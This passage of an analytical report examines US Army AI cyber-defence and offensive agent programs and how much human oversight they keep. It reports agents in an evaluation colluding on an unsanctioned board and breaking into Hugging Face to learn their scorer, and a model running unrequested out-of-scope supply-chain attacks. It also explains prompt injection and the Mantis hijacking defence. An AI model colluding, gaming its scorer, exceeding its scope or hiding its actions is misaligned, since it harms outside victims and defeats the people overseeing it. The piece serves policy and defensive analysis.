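The parameters may be looser in wartime. Executives from 14 technology companies took part in an Army wargame set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had escalated into a cyber war against US military networks. Breaking Defense reports plans for a "risk continuum" policy on when the Army might have to let agents act more freely. Pugh suggested the Army might accept more risk in conflict than in peacetime.

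Urgency is one argument for this, and another is that false alarms make up a smaller share of alerts when real attacks are common. But mistakes also do more harm in a war, when troops may need the machine that the agent has isolated, and an enemy has more reason to provoke such mistakes.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command also builds its own agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, revealed in August that he had set up Task Force Lexington in April to do this. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the task force had about eight to ten civilians and service members. The command already had 17 "agentic mission elements", and agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day. Eubank said the command had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their running costs.

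Each agent gets a job a person might do, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. It trains to the same standard as a person, then goes on a mission while somebody watches, and retrains if it makes a mistake (AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*). By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents work first in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and later on the Army's network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*).

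Ceder of *Military Times* reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an AI Governance Board that oversees ethics, compliance and the use of AI tools, and this may be the same board. Its approval would work like a standing permission for the agent to repeat the task without asking each time. It isn't publicly clear what evidence the board requires, or whether it has to reconsider when the agent's software changes.

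On October 12 Eubank said, "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop." A human *in* the loop usually approves an action before it happens, while one *on* the loop watches and can intervene. In August Eubank had said people were both "in and on the loop", and in October he also described human teams that check their agents' work daily. A daily check can catch a mistake and lead to retraining, but it comes too late to stop a bad isolation order. His remarks leave some doubt about whether a person approves every action beforehand.

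Keeping people in the loop will also get harder as agents do more. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytic support officer six months. If the officer checked all of that work at the old pace, most of the time saved would be lost. The command plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", though Eubank said the question for the Army would be whether people were ready to let an agent take action.

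### Letting AI write the rules

Brian Hermann, the program acquisition executive for cyber at the Defense Information Systems Agency, has described a further step in which people would at first review and approve each response rule that an AI system proposed. Later, they might become comfortable with a proposed rule "being effective right out of the gate", MeriTalk reports. This was a direction rather than an adopted plan, and Hermann said the Defense Department was not yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale.

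Hermann's arrangement would delegate more than the Griffin solicitation does. Under the solicitation, IRON would determine whether activity met a threshold set by an administrator. Under Hermann's arrangement, software would also write the rule, so the human permission would cover triggers and responses that nobody had read.

Hermann worried that an adversary might poison the AI and change how it responds. The allergy attack that Chung and Mok described in 2006 was an early version of this problem. As a compromise, a new rule could take effect immediately but expire after an hour unless someone approved it. This would keep the response fast and limit how long a poisoned rule could operate, though it might still do a lot of damage in an hour.

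### ECHOTRIBBLE

On October 19, 2026, The Intercept reported on documents about the Army's offensive program, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The military was trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, according to *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Army Cyber Command is developing the tool with an Army technology center and a defense nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia.

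A notice in July asked companies for a tool that could move through infrastructure by itself and neutralize threats or targets. A document for contractors described the program as mainly offensive and defined neutralizing a target as disabling it, permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the system. The nonprofit's project page states that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight" (Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026)).

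In a scenario that vendors saw in June, somebody loads the agent onto a laptop. The agent finds other possible targets on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. It reports to the Army as little as possible and destroys itself when its work is done, ideally before the victim notices.

Operators can give the agent initial triggers that determine what it attacks and where. These triggers may still not specify the route it takes, a problem that also arose with DARPA's botnet-cleaning agents. Hyrum Anderson, chief executive of the security company Abundant, asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility to reach an adversary's command server there, and take the utility down too. William Marcellino of RAND compared the agents with young Marines, whom the military trusts with live ammunition partly because they know enough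 about the world to recognize when they shouldn't fire. He said current public AI lacks that knowledge. Both comments appear in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*.

The program is at an early stage. The Army assessed proposals at an online event from October 6 to 8, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that it had selected one. It is not publicly known whether a working version exists. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

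### What separates the two programs

The Army wants Griffin, too, to help defenders neutralize threats faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The two programs nevertheless differ in all four parts of a pre-authorization:

| Part | IRON, under Project Griffin | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Activity that meets a threshold administrators have set | Initial triggers from operators |
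| Permitted actions | Commands to security tools, such as blocking, isolating and patching | Disable or delete a target; make copies of itself |
| Place of effect | The Army's part of the Pentagon network | Adversaries' networks, and possibly civilian networks along the way |
| Duty to stop and report | Kill switch, undo function and a ticket for every action | Self-destruction and as little reporting as possible |

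Purpose is the least reliable way to distinguish defensive from offensive operations. Under Directive 20, disabling a foreign server could be either, depending on the aim, even if the code was identical. Officials' language is also ambiguous. Pugh repeated the national cyber strategy's phrase about using agents for network "defense and disruption". Disruption could mean interrupting an intruder inside the Army's network or attacking one elsewhere.

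An order matters more in law because disabling that server would be a response action, which requires orders or presidential policy. An administrator's threshold for IRON isn't enough. But an order doesn't determine whether the operation is defensive, since commanders can order both defensive and offensive operations. It also doesn't protect a water utility whose network the agent enters by mistake.

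The programs differ more clearly on consent. The Army can agree to what IRON does to the Army's own computers, but neither an adversary nor the owner of a civilian machine on the route has agreed to anything.

The network on which an agent acts is the most useful dividing line, because engineers can build that limit into the system. If IRON can only send commands to tools that manage Army machines, it can't disable a foreign server even if it selects that response. ECHOTRIBBLE, by contrast, would carry its means of attack from one device to the next. Confining an agent to Army networks doesn't by itself make it safe. If the Army released ECHOTRIBBLE on its own network to hunt for malware, administrators might have no good record of what the agent had done and no way to reverse it.

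Automated responses can also extend beyond the Army's network without anyone deciding to start an offensive program. World Wide Technology is building connections between AI agents and the tools that cyber teams use, and Army Cyber Command's agents work on attack as well as defense. If somebody connected IRON to a tool that worked outside the Army's network, an alert that now triggers the isolation of a laptop could trigger an operation abroad. The NSA proposed a similar connection, in which Tutelage would pass targets to Quantum. Adding such a tool should therefore require the same approval as the operations it would make possible.

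### Whether a written limit binds an agent

A limit on an AI agent can be an instruction that the agent reads, such as "act only on Army machines", or a restriction that other software enforces. Events in 2026 gave reasons to distrust instructions and some reasons to distrust enforcement.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

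Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called the incident a "reality check" because no one had intended the agents to do this. The incentive behind the behavior is also a concern for defensive agents. If the Army judged IRON by how many alerts it resolved, for example, the easiest way for IRON to score well might be to interfere with the sensors that produce alerts.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment before the model's release. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters for dangerous activity. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust, against targets outside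 its assigned scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

The 29.2 percent figure doesn't apply to IRON. The institute's test measured how often a model would go out of scope when it could, and Astra had the means to carry out a complex attack. IRON is supposed to have a short list of defensive commands. Those restricted permissions would remove the opportunity, since an agent that can only request a firewall block on an address can't compromise a software supplier.

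How much the restrictions reduce the opportunity for misuse depends on what they permit. Permission to block traffic temporarily at a firewall gives an agent little to misuse. Permission to patch gives it much more, because an agent that can change programs on thousands of machines could also install something harmful on them. The Army could let the agent choose only from patches that another system has checked. Without such a check, permission to patch might give the agent much broader power than the rule suggests. The Hugging Face case suggests that agents may also find ways around the enforcement itself, so the Army would need to test whether its restrictions work.

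Astra went out of scope more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so good behavior by one model is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. If a contractor replaced the model behind IRON, the governance board would have reason to review its earlier approvals.

Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", and credited the command's tight framework. This is encouraging, but it would take many tasks to show that straying is rare. An agent that oversteps on average once in every 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without overstepping. A record built under tight limits is also weak evidence of how the agents would behave if the command relaxed those limits.

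### Mantis and planted instructions

An attacker may be able to make an agent stray through prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model mistakes for instructions. IRON would have to read alerts about intruders' activity, and those alerts may include file names, web addresses or messages that an intruder wrote. Sok was worried about this kind of exposure. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said.

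Defenders can exploit the same weakness. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defense against attacks run by language models. Mantis sets up decoy services with deliberate flaws. When an attacking agent tries to exploit one, Mantis automatically hides instructions in the decoy's reply. These can send the agent searching through an endless set of folders, or get it to run a command that gives the defender access to the machine running the agent. Mantis was more than 95 percent effective in the paper's experiments.

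That result applies to the models and attack tools of 2024, and developers have since worked to make models ignore planted instructions. Later tests suggest that the weakness persisted but that better-designed agents can resist it. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) used replies from a malicious web server to hijack an open-source hacking agent, then added several layers of protection against this. They did not test Mantis, so their work doesn't update its success rate.

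Mantis has a fairly good trigger, because legitimate users have little reason to attack a decoy. Its first kind of response, the pointless search, wastes the attacker's time and money without the defender leaving its own network to enter the attacker's machine. The Army plans something similar. Pugh said a future project would lure attackers away from the Army's "crown jewels" so that they spend "down their tokens" elsewhere. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

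The second response becomes an external response action when the attacker's machine runs the planted command, which until then is text on the defender's own server. The defender wrote the command to get into a computer without its owner's permission. For a private company in the United States, that could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even though the company might argue that the attacking agent fetched and ran the command itself, much as the hacker in the Georgian case opened the archive containing spyware.

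The owner of the attacking computer may not be the attacker, either. If Hugging Face had been running Mantis in July with the second response switched on, and the planted command had worked, Hugging Face might have gained access to computers belonging to OpenAI, which had not ordered the attack, or to another company whose machines the agents were using.
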